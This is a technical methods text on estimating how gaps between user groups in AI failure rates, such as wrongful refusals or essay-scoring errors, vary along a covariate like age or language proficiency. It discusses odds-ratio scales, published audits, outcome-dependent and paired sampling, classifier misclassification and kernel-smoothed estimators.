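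Non-collapsibility has less effect when failures are rare. If group A's rates were 0.1% and 1%, and the odds ratio were still 9 in each band, the marginal odds ratio would be 8.74. Odds and risks are nearly equal at such low rates, so the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, which is collapsible. An audit of wrongful refusals at 1 or 2% can usually ignore non-collapsibility if no subset of requests has a high refusal rate, but an audit of errors on difficult questions cannot ignore it.

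A curve for OR(x) has a similar problem, because it conditions on the covariate and averages over everything else. Suppose group A's risk of error is 30% on every question from 30-year-olds, while 70-year-olds send an even mix of easy questions, where group A's risk is 10%, and hard ones, where it is 50%. If the odds ratio is 9 for every kind of question, the curve will still fall from 9 at age 30 to 5.44 at age 70. Group A's average risk is 30% at both ages, so its error rate would not reveal the different mix of questions.

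### Gaps that depend on the scale

An auditor who wants to know whether a gap widens with age has to choose a scale on which to measure it.

| Risk in A | Risk in B | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 | 2.02 |
| 10% | 11% | 1 point | 1.1 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 | 1.59 |
| 10% | 18.3% | 8.3 points | 1.83 | 2.02 |

Suppose the first row describes young users and the other rows describe three possible results for old users. If old users face risks of 10% and 11%, the gap stays at one percentage point while the odds ratio falls almost to 1. With risks of 10% and 18.3%, the odds ratio does not change, but the gap in points is eight times as large. With risks of 10% and 15%, the two measures move in opposite directions, as the odds ratio falls from 2.02 to 1.59 while the gap grows from one point to five. All of these descriptions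 are correct, so "the gap widens with age" means little unless the report names the scale.

A reversal in which group has the higher risk appears whether the groups are compared by odds ratio, risk ratio or risk difference. Odds rise whenever risk rises, so the odds ratio is above 1 exactly when the risk ratio is above 1 and the risk difference is positive. If group B has the higher risk at age 30 and group A has it at age 70, all three measures change direction at the same age between the two. A reversal is therefore a more reliable finding than a change in the size of the gap, which can depend on the measure, although sampling error can produce an apparent reversal.

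### The case for and against the odds ratio

One argument for the odds ratio is that it can take any positive value unless group A's risk is 0 or 100%. A risk ratio can't reach 2 once group A's risk exceeds 50%, so a curve of risk ratios tends to flatten toward 1 as failures become common, even if nothing else about the gap changes.

Unlike a ratio of rates, the odds ratio also carries the same information whichever outcome the auditor counts. In *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024), COMPAS satisfied the disparate impact criterion, which uses the ratio of the groups' positive-label rates, but failed the criterion that uses the difference between those rates. The disparate impact criterion is based on the assumption that a positive label is an advantage, whereas in COMPAS it means high risk. The paper dropped the measure from its COMPAS analysis.

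A third argument for the odds ratio is that researchers can estimate it from data sampled by outcome. Ge and Díaz (2026) note in *Orthogonal machine learning for conditional odds and risk ratios* that the average risk difference cannot always be recovered from such samples.

*On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) disputes a weaker argument, that the odds ratio is naturally more constant across populations than the other measures, and attributes this impression to how people choose to specify their models. Ge and Díaz note that a logistic regression without interaction terms forces the odds ratio to be the same for everyone, whatever the data look like. An auditor should therefore not assume that the odds ratio is constant by default or treat variation in it as an anomaly.

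Two drawbacks of the odds ratio are that it is non-collapsible and that readers easily mistake it for a risk ratio. *Regression and Causality* (2020) recommends the risk ratio for most questions about a whole population, and warns that a conditional odds ratio can point in the opposite direction from the marginal one. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) also argues for the risk ratio, because risk differences understate disparities when failures are rare and because regulators often set their limits as ratios. The best-known limit is the American "four-fifths rule", under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. However, the objection to risk differences supports the odds ratio equally well.

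For wrongful refusals, then, the choice between the two ratios hardly affects the result, and the odds ratio is preferable because it allows sampling by outcome. The choice matters more for common errors, where the odds ratio is still suitable for finding a reversal, but the auditor should also plot each group's risk along the covariate.

### COMPAS by age

In their report *Causal ANOVA Applied to COMPAS*, Xiong and Gao (2026) examine whether the role of race changes with age in the COMPAS data. The outcome they study is whether defendants reoffended within two years, not whether COMPAS made errors. They measure "explainability", roughly the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from a given trait under an assumed causal model. For race, this share rises from 0.035 among defendants under 25 to 0.049 at ages 25 to 45 and 0.100 above 45.

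The coefficients of the report's logistic regression imply that Black men have higher odds of reoffending than White men at every age, with odds ratios of 1.55 under 25, 1.49 at 25 to 45 and 1.82 above 45. Neither interaction between age and being White is statistically significant (p = 0.82 and p = 0.19). The explainability of race nearly triples while the odds ratio changes little, so the answer again depends on the scale. It also depends on the estimation method, since replacing the more flexible model with a linear one reduces the interaction between race and age from 0.0229 to 0.0001. Because explainability is never negative, it could not show a reversal even if there were one.

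Among women, the same coefficients do change direction. The odds ratio between Black and White women is 1.82 under 25, 0.84 at ages 25 to 45 and 0.93 above 45. The evidence for this reversal is weak because it rests largely on one of six three-way interactions in the regression, with a p-value of 0.039. Xiong and Gao also chose, from 24 combinations of reference categories, the one that produced the most significant coefficients.

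Other studies examine COMPAS's errors directly. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) compared COMPAS with a model based only on the number of prior offences. Among young men, the gap in false alarms between Black and White defendants was large for COMPAS and almost zero for the simpler model, but the overall figures did not show this contrast. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) searched for the subgroups with the most excessive false alarms. When it looked for age bias, it found these false alarms among defendants under 25 arrested on felony charges.

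Tang, Xie and Zhu's *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) looks instead at how often COMPAS is right when it labels a defendant high-risk. Among those labelled high-risk, Black defendants reoffended more often than White defendants, by at least 2.5 percentage points at 90% confidence. For Black men under 25 the lower bound is 7.95 points, but this doesn't show that the racial gap is concentrated among the young, because the comparison is with White defendants of all ages and both sexes. Men under 25 of all races exceed the same benchmark by at least 6.55 points. Youth and sex may well explain much of the gap, though this evidence is only suggestive because the group includes the young Black men. Comparing Black and White men of the same age would separate the effect of race from those of age and sex.

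### Gaps that change sign in published audits

As of December 2026, no published audit of an AI system appears to show a gap between two user groups that changes sign along a continuous user covariate. Few audits could have found one, since most divide continuous traits into categories or fit a straight line. Newer tools avoid this. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026), for example, adapts an algorithm from psychometrics to search continuous covariates without binning them. The algorithm looks for subgroups in which a model performs differently, which is not quite the same as looking for a change in the gap between two groups.

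The closest case is an audit of automated essay scoring, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed used a version of Gemma 3 trained on 480 human-scored essays to score 12,100 others from the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. An error is a score in a different proficiency band from the one human raters chose. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy rates Gayed reports for German and Japanese writers.

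| Proficiency band | Errors, German writers | Errors, Japanese writers | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | 84 of 233 (36.1%) | 7.1 (1.9 to 26) |
| Medium | 150 of 412 (36.4%) | 55 of 679 (8.1%) | 6.5 (4.6 to 9.1) |
| High | 97 of 673 (14.4%) | 91 of 188 (48.4%) | 0.18 (0.13 to 0.26) |
| All | 259 of 1,100 (23.5%) | 230 of 1,100 (20.9%) | 1.16 (0.95 to 1.42) |

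Overall, the odds of an error don't differ significantly between German and Japanese writers. At medium proficiency, they are more than six times as high for German writers, but at high proficiency they are more than five times as high for Japanese writers. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a reversal this large. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, 1.38, doesn't show the reversal either.

Gayed attributes the reversal to the model's tendency to score German writers above average and Japanese writers below average within every band. An essay in the high band can only be misplaced downward, so this tendency produces errors for Japanese writers there. At medium proficiency, it pushes German essays up into the high band, which counts as an error but benefits the writer. If the auditor counted only scores that were too low, Japanese writers would probably be worse off in both bands and the reversal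 would disappear. When errors can help or hurt the user, an audit should therefore count the two kinds separately.

Even the tendency may not be a bias. The high band covers human scores from 4 to 5, and German essays may cluster near the top of it and Japanese essays near the bottom. The model would then be right to score them differently, but the band would be too wide to show this. The public data do not include the exact human scores needed to check this.

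*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested face detectors on degraded images from four collections and found that a gender gap in errors varied with age, though the ages are those of the people photographed, not of users. In one collection, the odds ratio for errors between masculine-presenting and feminine-presenting people rose from 1.040 at ages 19 to 45 to 1.138 above 65. In another, it peaked at 1.395 in the middle age group. In the other two, the gap sometimes reversed, with feminine-presenting people having the higher error rate.

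*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026), a hiring audit, found that women were shortlisted less often than men in all four age groups, but the size of the gap varied. The audit analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use commercial software to search for candidates and draw up shortlists. Women's shortlisting rate was 94% of men's at ages 16 to 25, 87% at 26 to 35, 93% at 36 to 45 and 77% at 46 to 55. The gap was widest in the oldest group but did not widen steadily with age. Its direction differed by type of contract, since women's rate was 76% of men's for full-time jobs and 103% for part-time ones, but the part-time gap was tiny.

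Galdón-Clavell says an aggregate audit would miss these gaps, because women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a statistically significant difference. But those figures describe hiring, and the gaps arise in shortlisting, where the aggregate rates for men and women also differed. The overall shortlisting gap narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Over the same years, the shortlisting rate fell by half, from roughly 18% to 9%, which would have cut the gap to a little over 3 points if the ratio between women's and men's rates had stayed the same. The rest of the narrowing came from a change in that ratio.

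## Collecting data that can support a local estimate

Gayed's essay-scoring data showed a clear reversal between medium and high proficiency, but the low band had too few German writers for a precise odds ratio. Estimating a curve for OR(x) requires enough people from both groups, and enough failures among them, near every value of x. Whether the data meet this requirement depends largely on choices the auditor makes before the model answers any requests.

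### Choosing and measuring the covariate

The auditor should choose the covariate and its range before seeing any outcomes. Someone who tests four unrelated covariates at the 5% level has a 19% chance of finding at least one "significant" pattern even if no real pattern exists, and will be tempted to report only that one.

The sample must include users from both groups throughout the covariate's range. Ge and Díaz assume that the probability of belonging to either group is above zero at every covariate value, but a real sample can meet that condition and still have too few users from one group. Suppose 500 users are aged about 70 and only ten of them (2%) belong to group B. At a refusal rate of 2%, those ten would produce 0.2 refusals on average. An auditor can count the users in each group along the range without looking at outcomes, recruit more where one group is scarce, and omit the curve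 where recruitment fails. A later section covers how many failures are enough.

Age is easy to measure if users report it honestly, but language proficiency is harder. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how 480 people reacted to chatbot refusals, asked participants to rate their own English in a few categories, such as "fluent". Everyone in a category gets the same value, so a kernel has few distinct values to smooth over. A test gives a finer scale but takes up the user's time.

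Software can estimate proficiency from a user's messages, which is the only practical method for large logs. The estimate should use only text written before the audited response, since a refusal may change how the user writes afterward. It must also be equally accurate for both groups. If the software scores a dialect common in group B as poor English, the curve will compare group B's users with less fluent users from group A.

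### Logs, recruited users and personas

Logged conversations contain the requests people make in actual use, so they can show whether failures there are associated with the user's group, but they seldom include the user's traits. *RealCompanion* (2026) collected real long-running conversations, and the demographic fields were empty in 156 of 160 cases. When traits are missing, the auditor has to survey the users or link the logs to account records, and the users who agree to this may differ from those who don't. A gap in failure rates between groups in logged data may also come from differences in what the groups ask for.

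Recruited users can report their traits and all attempt the same tasks. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE) in three age bands. Each person attempted four retail tasks, such as returning an order, by chatting with an agent built on GPT-4o. The odds ratios below, calculated from the reported success rates, are the odds of failure for AAVE speakers divided by those for Standard American English speakers.

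| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, AAVE | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 1.39 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 1.64 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 2.17 |

This is close to the data an audit of OR(x) would need. The gap appears to widen with age, but the evidence for this is weaker than Seshadri and colleagues suggest. They show a gap in each of the two older bands (p = 0.01 and p = 0.001), which does not establish that the gap differs between ages. They aimed for about 40 people per group but found only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over. The log odds ratios of the youngest and oldest bands differ by 0.44, with a standard error of roughly 0.36 at these sample sizes, so the increase could be due to chance.

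Recruitment also limited which users the study covered. Every participant claimed to be at least proficient in English, so the results do not extend to less fluent users, and participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were all under 35. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with human users and attributed 62% of the failures to the user, often because of a misunderstanding. An auditor has to decide in advance whether such failures count against the model.

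Using a language model to simulate users costs little and can fill any gap in the sample. Seshadri and colleagues had models attempt the tasks as customers, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers used polite expressions in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people. Across levels of task difficulty, the agent's success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with real users by an average of 11.7 percentage points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Substituting simulated users would therefore misstate results more for AAVE speakers than for Standard American English speakers.

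Those simulated customers had no stated identity, and giving them one may not help much. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that models given a profile answer the way people expect someone with that profile to answer, and do so more consistently than real people with the profile. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, point out that one person's behaviour varies more between contexts than people vary from one another. They prove, under two assumptions, that no set of fixed personas, however detailed, can reproduce the part of a population's behaviour that is specific to that population and its circumstances.

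The other common use of personas is to add a statement such as "I am 70 years old" to an ordinary request. This shows how the model reacts to the statement, but not how it treats real 70-year-old users, who rarely state their age and may phrase requests differently from 30-year-olds.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by signalling age, gender or race to seven models in six ways. Stating the trait in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons, while including real people's earlier conversations did so in 9. In seven of those nine, no other cue produced the same differences. Models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users, and told them to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often, but only when the prompt stated their age.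 Some of the differences produced by the real conversations may be spurious, since there were only five conversations per group and the researchers did not control their topics.

How users' identity is signalled can even change the direction of a gap. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements across 14.8 million prompts. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, its answers appeared more favourable to Black users than to White users with some cues, and less favourable with others. An auditor who draws a curve from stated ages should therefore label it as the effect of stating an age. The auditor also has to state many different ages to get a curve. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) described its users only as "younger" or "older",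 which gives just two points.

### Keeping all the failures and some of the successes

Recording every user's group and covariate is expensive, and most of the money goes on requests that the model answered. In *outcome-dependent sampling*, which epidemiologists call a case-control design, the auditor keeps all or most of the failures and a random share of the non-failures.

Let k₁ be the share of failures kept at x and k₀ the share of non-failures. If neither share depends on group, the four cells of the sampled table are proportional to k₁p₁₁(x), k₀p₁₂(x), k₁p₂₁(x) and k₀p₂₂(x). Its odds ratio is

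[k₁p₁₁(x) × k₀p₂₂(x)] / [k₀p₁₂(x) × k₁p₂₁(x)] = OR(x)

because both shares appear once above the line and once below it. In the first section's refusal example, keeping every refusal and one answered request in ten left the odds ratio at 2.02 and raised the standard error of its logarithm only from 0.195 to 0.206. In return, the auditor has to establish the user's group and covariate, and check that the model should have answered, for 908 requests instead of 8,000.

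The shares may differ between ages as long as they are equal for the two groups at each age. They should change gradually with age, because the kernel-smoothed estimate at 70 also uses people aged 65 and 75. Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010), in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*, prove that the conditional odds ratio is also unchanged when selection depends on the group and the covariate but not on the outcome. An auditor can therefore recruit extra members of group B at ages where they are scarce. Their results also imply that if the auditor matches each refused request to an answered one on the same topic, the analysis must compare the groups within topics as well as at equal x.

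Guo and colleagues show that the kernel estimate of OR(x) remains consistent under this kind of sampling, so it approaches the true curve as the sample grows. Their experiments do not show how accurate the estimate is in a sample of realistic size. In an experiment on spam email, they kept positive outcomes with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, but then averaged the log odds ratio over 50 covariate values to improve the estimate of a different quantity.

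The main drawback is that the sample no longer gives the model's true failure rate. In the reduced sample, 80 of 472 requests from group B and 40 of 436 from group A are refusals, so the apparent refusal rates are 16.9% and 9.2% instead of 2% and 1%. An auditor can recover the true rates by multiplying the number of answered requests by ten, but only if they recorded that one in ten was kept. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) shows how sample selection can unintentionally distort the rate. It found an explicit refusal in 138 of 450 labelled conversations, but its rules for choosing them favoured conversations in which the model had not simply written a program, so the resulting 30.7% is not the refusal rate in ordinary use.

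A worse problem arises when the share kept depends on group. Suppose an auditor learns of refusals only from complaints, and 20% of refused users in group A complain but only 10% of those in group B. The odds ratio falls by half, from 2.02 to 1.01, and the gap nearly disappears. If the complaint rates differ only among older users, that difference alone will make the curve slope downward with age.

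Low participation can have the same effect. *Bias due to differential participation in case-control studies* (Aigner, Grittner and Becher, 2018) shows that odds ratios become biased when the traits that affect participation are related to both exposure and outcome. The bias is sometimes small. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* analyses a health survey in which the odds ratio between smoking and having a proctoscopic examination was 0.69 for all respondents and 0.76 for those who let researchers link their records. The association would have changed direction only if participation had depended much more strongly on both traits.

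Outcome-dependent sampling also requires someone to find the failures first. Software can search for refusals with little effort, but finding wrong answers may mean checking every response, in which case the auditor saves only the work of recording traits for users who aren't sampled. If the software misses a larger share of refusals in one group, the share of failures kept depends on group again. The auditor can correct this by checking the sampled responses by hand and weighting each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. In this example, the weight is 1 for flagged responses and 10 for the others. The weighting increases variance because each missed refusal in the sample counts ten times.

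### Sending one request under both group labels

Instead of comparing different users' requests, an auditor can send each request twice, once under each group label, with the same stated age. This *paired design* removes differences in content between the groups and guarantees that both occur at every age. In an invented example, 4,000 requests produce these results:

| | Refused under A | Answered under A |
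|---|---|---|
| Refused under B | 30 | 50 |
| Answered under B | 10 | 3,910 |

Of the 4,000 requests, 3,940 had the same result under both labels, so only the other 60, the *discordant pairs*, are evidence of which group the model favours. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the standard analysis, where the odds ratio is b/c, the number of discordant pairs in one direction divided by the number in the other. Here it is 50/10 = 5. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/50 + 1/10) = 0.35, which gives a 95% interval of 2.5 to 9.9.

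The model refused 80 requests under B and 40 under A, so a table that ignores the pairing gives an odds ratio of 2.02, as before. This differs from the paired estimate of 5 because the odds ratio is non-collapsible. The paired estimate compares the groups on the same request, while 2.02 averages over requests with very different chances of refusal. Smoothing the refusals as if they were unpaired estimates the averaged version of OR(x). The ratio of b and c, each smoothed separately, estimates the version for a given request. Auditors should state which version their curve shows.

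When there are few discordant pairs, an exact binomial test is safer than the usual approximation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a comparison of two models in which the approximate p-value was 0.049 and the exact one was 0.054.

Discordant pairs can also come from randomness. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that auditors should compare the effect of changing a person's identity with the effect of a harmless rewording, since either can change a model's output. Pure noise should produce about as many discordant pairs in each direction, so it does not by itself make one group look worse off. But if an audit finds 60 discordant pairs, the group label may have mattered in fewer than 60 of them.

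Sending each request ten times provides less than ten times as much evidence. If the model always refuses a particular request, the last nine refusals add nothing to the first. The auditor therefore gains more from new requests than from repeats. When calculating intervals, the auditor should resample whole requests, keeping all the responses to each one together.

### Errors in the labels

An automated classifier that labels responses as refusals makes two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of true refusals that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other responses that it leaves unflagged. If the true risk is r, the apparent risk is

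r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, true risks of 1% and 2% appear as 1.40% and 2.29%, and the odds ratio falls from 2.02 to 1.66. The table gives this case and four others with the same sensitivity.

| True risk in A and B | Specificity in A and B | True odds ratio | Apparent odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 99.5% and 99.5% | 2.02 | 1.66 |
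| 1% and 2% | 100% and 100% | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 10% and 18.3% | 99.5% and 99.5% | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| 1% and 1% | 99.5% and 99% | 1 | 1.36 |
| 1% and 1.2% | 99% and 99.5% | 1.20 | 0.83 |

When failures are rare, false alarms bias the odds ratio more than missed failures do. Even at a specificity of 99.5%, more than a third of the flagged responses in group A are false alarms, whereas missing a tenth of the refusals in both groups barely changes the odds ratio. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports a similar pattern in simulations. Imperfect sensitivity alone changed the odds ratio by a factor of 1.01 to 1.03 when sensitivity was equal in both groups. Lowering specificity to 99% moved the odds ratio toward 1 by a factor of 1.08 to 1.38, depending on the scenario.

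Classifier errors can also make a constant odds ratio appear to vary. If the first and third rows describe users aged 30 and 70, the apparent odds ratio rises from 1.66 to 1.95, although the true ratio is constant and the classifier is equally accurate at both ages. This happens because the same false positive rate distorts the ratio less where refusals are common. When specificity differs between groups, as in the last two rows, the classifier can create an apparent gap where none exists or reverse a real one. This could easily happen along a scale of proficiency if models respond to unclear messages with questions that the classifier mistakes for refusals.

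*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common ways to detect refusals: searching for phrases such as "I cannot", using a trained classifier, or asking a general language model to judge. Phrase searches vary most in quality. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a phrase search found only 36% of the refusals among 50 responses. The one in *Dialect vs Demographics* found about 98.5% of the refusals in an audit of 504 responses, with no false alarms. However, the researchers had built its phrase list from sample responses in the same experiment.

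Trained classifiers and language-model judges usually agree with people on 90 to 96% of responses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the WildGuard classifier matched the human consensus on 96.3% of responses to a test that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. A language-model judge was right on 95 of 100 responses in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026). In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o reached 94.0% and a cheaper specialized judge 90.0%. Two human annotators in that paper agreed with each other on 90.5%, and such disagreement limits how accurate any classifier can appear.

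These figures are a poor guide to an audit of ordinary requests, because refusals are far more common in most validation samples than in normal use, and accuracy in a rare category can be much worse than the average. The classifier that Khorramrouz and Levy used was about 92% accurate overall, but scored only 52% and 58% against two annotators on complying responses, which made up 3.8% of their sample. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), seven of the eight disagreements with a human reader were false alarms, the more harmful kind of error here, although the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult responses. None of these validations reports accuracy by user group.

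For an audit of rare refusals, the simplest remedy is to have people read every flagged response. In the example with 8,000 requests, the classifier would flag about 147. Removing the false alarms brings the odds ratio back to 2.02, provided the classifier misses the same share of refusals in both groups. If it found 95% of refusals in A but 85% in B, the odds ratio would be 1.80 even without the false alarms. The readers should not know the user's group, and they need to judge whether each refusal was wrongful, which a refusal classifier does not do.

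When there are too many flagged responses to read, the auditor can estimate sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled sample, then solve the formula above for r. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with intervals that account for uncertainty in both the audit and the labelled sample. That uncertainty can be large. If the classifier wrongly flags 2 of 400 answered requests, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.8%. The upper end exceeds group A's apparent refusal rate of 1.40%, so the corrected rate could be zero.

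Sensitivity is hard to estimate for rare conditions because a random sample contains few cases. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* explains that 500 randomly sampled medical records contain only about ten cases of a condition with a prevalence of 2%. If the algorithm finds nine of them, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 60% to 99.5%. The paper recommends sampling flagged records more heavily and correcting the estimate for this oversampling.

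The labelled sample has to cover both groups across the range of x, because a correction estimated on one group can make the comparison worse when applied to both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this for comparisons between models. On biology questions, one judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen 2.5 than for Gemma 3. Applying one correction to both models' scores can then give a confident result in the wrong direction, as it did in one of Fiedler's comparisons. The classifier's accuracy could likewise differ between groups of users if the model answers them in different styles, so the auditor should estimate it separately for each group and check whether it changes along x.

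## Estimating the odds-ratio curve

Once every user in the sample has a group, a covariate value and a checked outcome, a short formula gives an estimate of OR(x). The only difficult choice is the bandwidth.

### From a test to a curve

The estimator began as part of a test for conditional independence. In a conference talk, *Nonparametric test for conditional independence in two-way contingency tables*, Geenens (2007) complained that statisticians almost always estimated the probabilities in such tables with logistic regression and seldom checked its assumptions. Geenens and Simar instead estimated them by kernel smoothing and combined the results into a single statistic for the whole covariate range. That statistic can show that group and outcome are associated, but not at which covariate values. It also gave too many false positives in small and moderate samples, which Hui and Geenens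 (2012) corrected with a bootstrap in *Nonparametric bootstrap tests of conditional independence in two-way contingency tables*. In their paper on OR(x), Hui and Geenens kept the smoothed probabilities separate at each x. Chen and colleagues' two kernel estimators are related to the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio and intended for sparse data.

### The plug-in estimate

Suppose the covariate is a language test score from 0 to 100. The table for OR(50) includes users with scores near 50 and gives less weight to those whose scores are further from 50.

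The *kernel*, K, is the function that sets the weights. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(u) = exp(−u²/2)/√(2π), where u is the distance from x measured in bandwidths. With a bandwidth of 8 points, a user 24 points from x has 1% of the weight of a user exactly at x. Other bell-shaped kernels would do about as well. Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, notes that for the related problem of estimating a density, common kernels differ very little in error, but the bandwidth matters a great deal.

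The estimated probability of a cell is the weighted share of users who fall in it:

p̂ᵢⱼ(x) = Σₖ K((x − Xₖ)/h) Zₖᵢⱼ / Σₖ K((x − Xₖ)/h)

Here Xₖ is the covariate of user k, h is the bandwidth, and Zₖᵢⱼ is 1 if user k is in cell ij and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all n users. Statisticians call this the *Nadaraya-Watson estimator*. Putting the four estimates into the definition of the conditional odds ratio gives the *plug-in estimate*:

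ÔR(x) = [p̂₁₁(x) × p̂₂₂(x)] / [p̂₁₂(x) × p̂₂₁(x)]

Because the Nadaraya-Watson estimator is a weighted average of zeros and ones, it always lies between 0 and 1. A common alternative, the *local linear* estimator, fits a weighted straight line around each x. It usually has less bias, but García-Portugués (2026), in *Nonparametric Statistics*, warns that it can fall outside that range when the outcome is binary. If the refusal rate is 1%, a small error could push the estimate below zero, and a negative probability would make the odds ratio meaningless.

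Hui and Geenens follow Geenens and Simar in using one bandwidth for all four cells, although in theory each cell has its own best bandwidth because some of the probabilities change faster with x than others. With one bandwidth, the cells share the same weights, so their estimated probabilities add up to 1 and the denominators cancel in the odds ratio. This leaves the ordinary odds ratio of a table of weighted counts, as Guo and colleagues' version shows. With separate bandwidths, the auditor might compare refusals among users who score 30 to 70 with answered requests among users who score 45 to 55.

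### The amended estimate

The plug-in estimate is unreliable when a cell is nearly empty, because a tiny probability makes the ratio either huge or close to zero. Hui and Geenens therefore add a small amount, ε(x), to every cell probability. Their *amended estimator* of log OR(x) is

log{ [p̂₁₁(x) + ε(x)] [p̂₂₂(x) + ε(x)] / ( [p̂₁₂(x) + ε(x)] [p̂₂₁(x) + ε(x)] ) }, with ε(x) = ν₀ / (2nhf(x))

The density f(x) is the share of users near x per unit of the covariate. The constant ν₀ is the integral of the squared kernel, ∫K(u)²du, which is 0.5/√π = 0.282 for the Gaussian.

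The amount looks arbitrary until one works out how much data the estimate uses. In an ordinary sample of m people, the variance of a proportion p is p(1 − p)/m. The variance of the kernel estimate is approximately p(1 − p) × ν₀/(nhf(x)). The two are equal when

m(x) = nhf(x)/ν₀

This is the *effective local sample size*, the number of equally weighted observations that would carry as much information as the kernel-weighted data near x. García-Portugués uses the same term for nh, the sample size times the bandwidth. Precision grows with nh, but nh is not a count of people. With 2,000 users and a bandwidth of 8 points, it would be 16,000.

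The added amount ε(x) equals 1/(2m(x)). Multiplying each bracket in the amended estimator by m(x) gives m(x)p̂ᵢⱼ(x) + ½ and leaves the ratio unchanged. The estimator therefore makes the familiar correction of adding one half to each cell, here in a local table of m(x) observations. Hui and Geenens describe it as the counterpart of an adjustment that Haldane proposed for ordinary tables in 1955.

With a Gaussian kernel, each user has the weight exp(−u²/2), so a user exactly at x has a weight of 1. Each local count is the sum of the weights in its cell multiplied by √2, which is K(0)/ν₀. The four counts sum to m(x). This calculation uses the kernel estimate of f(x) with the same bandwidth, as Hui and Geenens do.

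### A worked point

Suppose the sample has 2,000 users with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, half of them in each group at every score. The density f(x) is then 0.01 per point. With a Gaussian kernel and h = 8,

m(50) = 2,000 × 8 × 0.01 / 0.282 = 567

That is as many users as score between about 36 and 64. If the smoothed refusal rates at 50 are 2% in group B and 1% in group A, the local table looks like this:

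| | Wrongly refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Group B | 5.7 | 277.9 |
| Group A | 2.8 | 280.8 |

The plug-in log odds ratio is 0.70, an odds ratio of 2.02. Adding one half to each cell gives 0.63, an odds ratio of 1.87. The interval around either figure will be wide because a sample of 2,000 users provides fewer than nine refusals at this point on the curve.

The amended estimate of 0.63 is preferable to the 0.70 implied by the smoothed rates because it corrects for a bias caused by small counts. Local counts vary from sample to sample, and a shortfall changes the logarithm of a small count more than an equal excess does. Going from three refusals to two lowers the logarithm by 0.41, while going from three to four raises it by only 0.29. Estimates based on the rarest cell are therefore too extreme on average. Here the rarest cell, refusals in group A, is in the denominator, so the plug-in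 log odds ratio is too high by about 0.09 on average. If the true rates were 2% and 1% and the local refusal counts followed the usual Poisson distribution for rare events, the amended estimate would average about 0.70, the true log odds ratio, over repeated samples.

The correction has a larger effect when the local table is smaller, so the same rates with m(x) = 100 would give an amended estimate of 0.42. As m(x) approaches zero, the added halves outweigh the data and the estimate also approaches zero. A curve that falls toward "no gap" at one end of the range may do so only because there are few users there, so the auditor should plot m(x) beneath it.

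### Bias from a wide window

Hui and Geenens derive an approximation for the bias of the estimated log odds ratio, meaning the difference between its average over repeated samples and the truth:

bias ≈ h²κ₂ Σ ± bᵢⱼ(x)/pᵢⱼ(x) + [ε(x) − ν₀/(2nhf(x))] Σ ± 1/pᵢⱼ(x)

where

bᵢⱼ(x) = pᵢⱼ″(x)/2 + pᵢⱼ′(x) f′(x)/f(x)

Each sum covers the four cells, with a plus sign for p₁₁ and p₂₂ and a minus sign for p₁₂ and p₂₁. Single and double primes denote first and second derivatives. κ₂ is the variance of the kernel, ∫u²K(u)du, which is 1 for the Gaussian.

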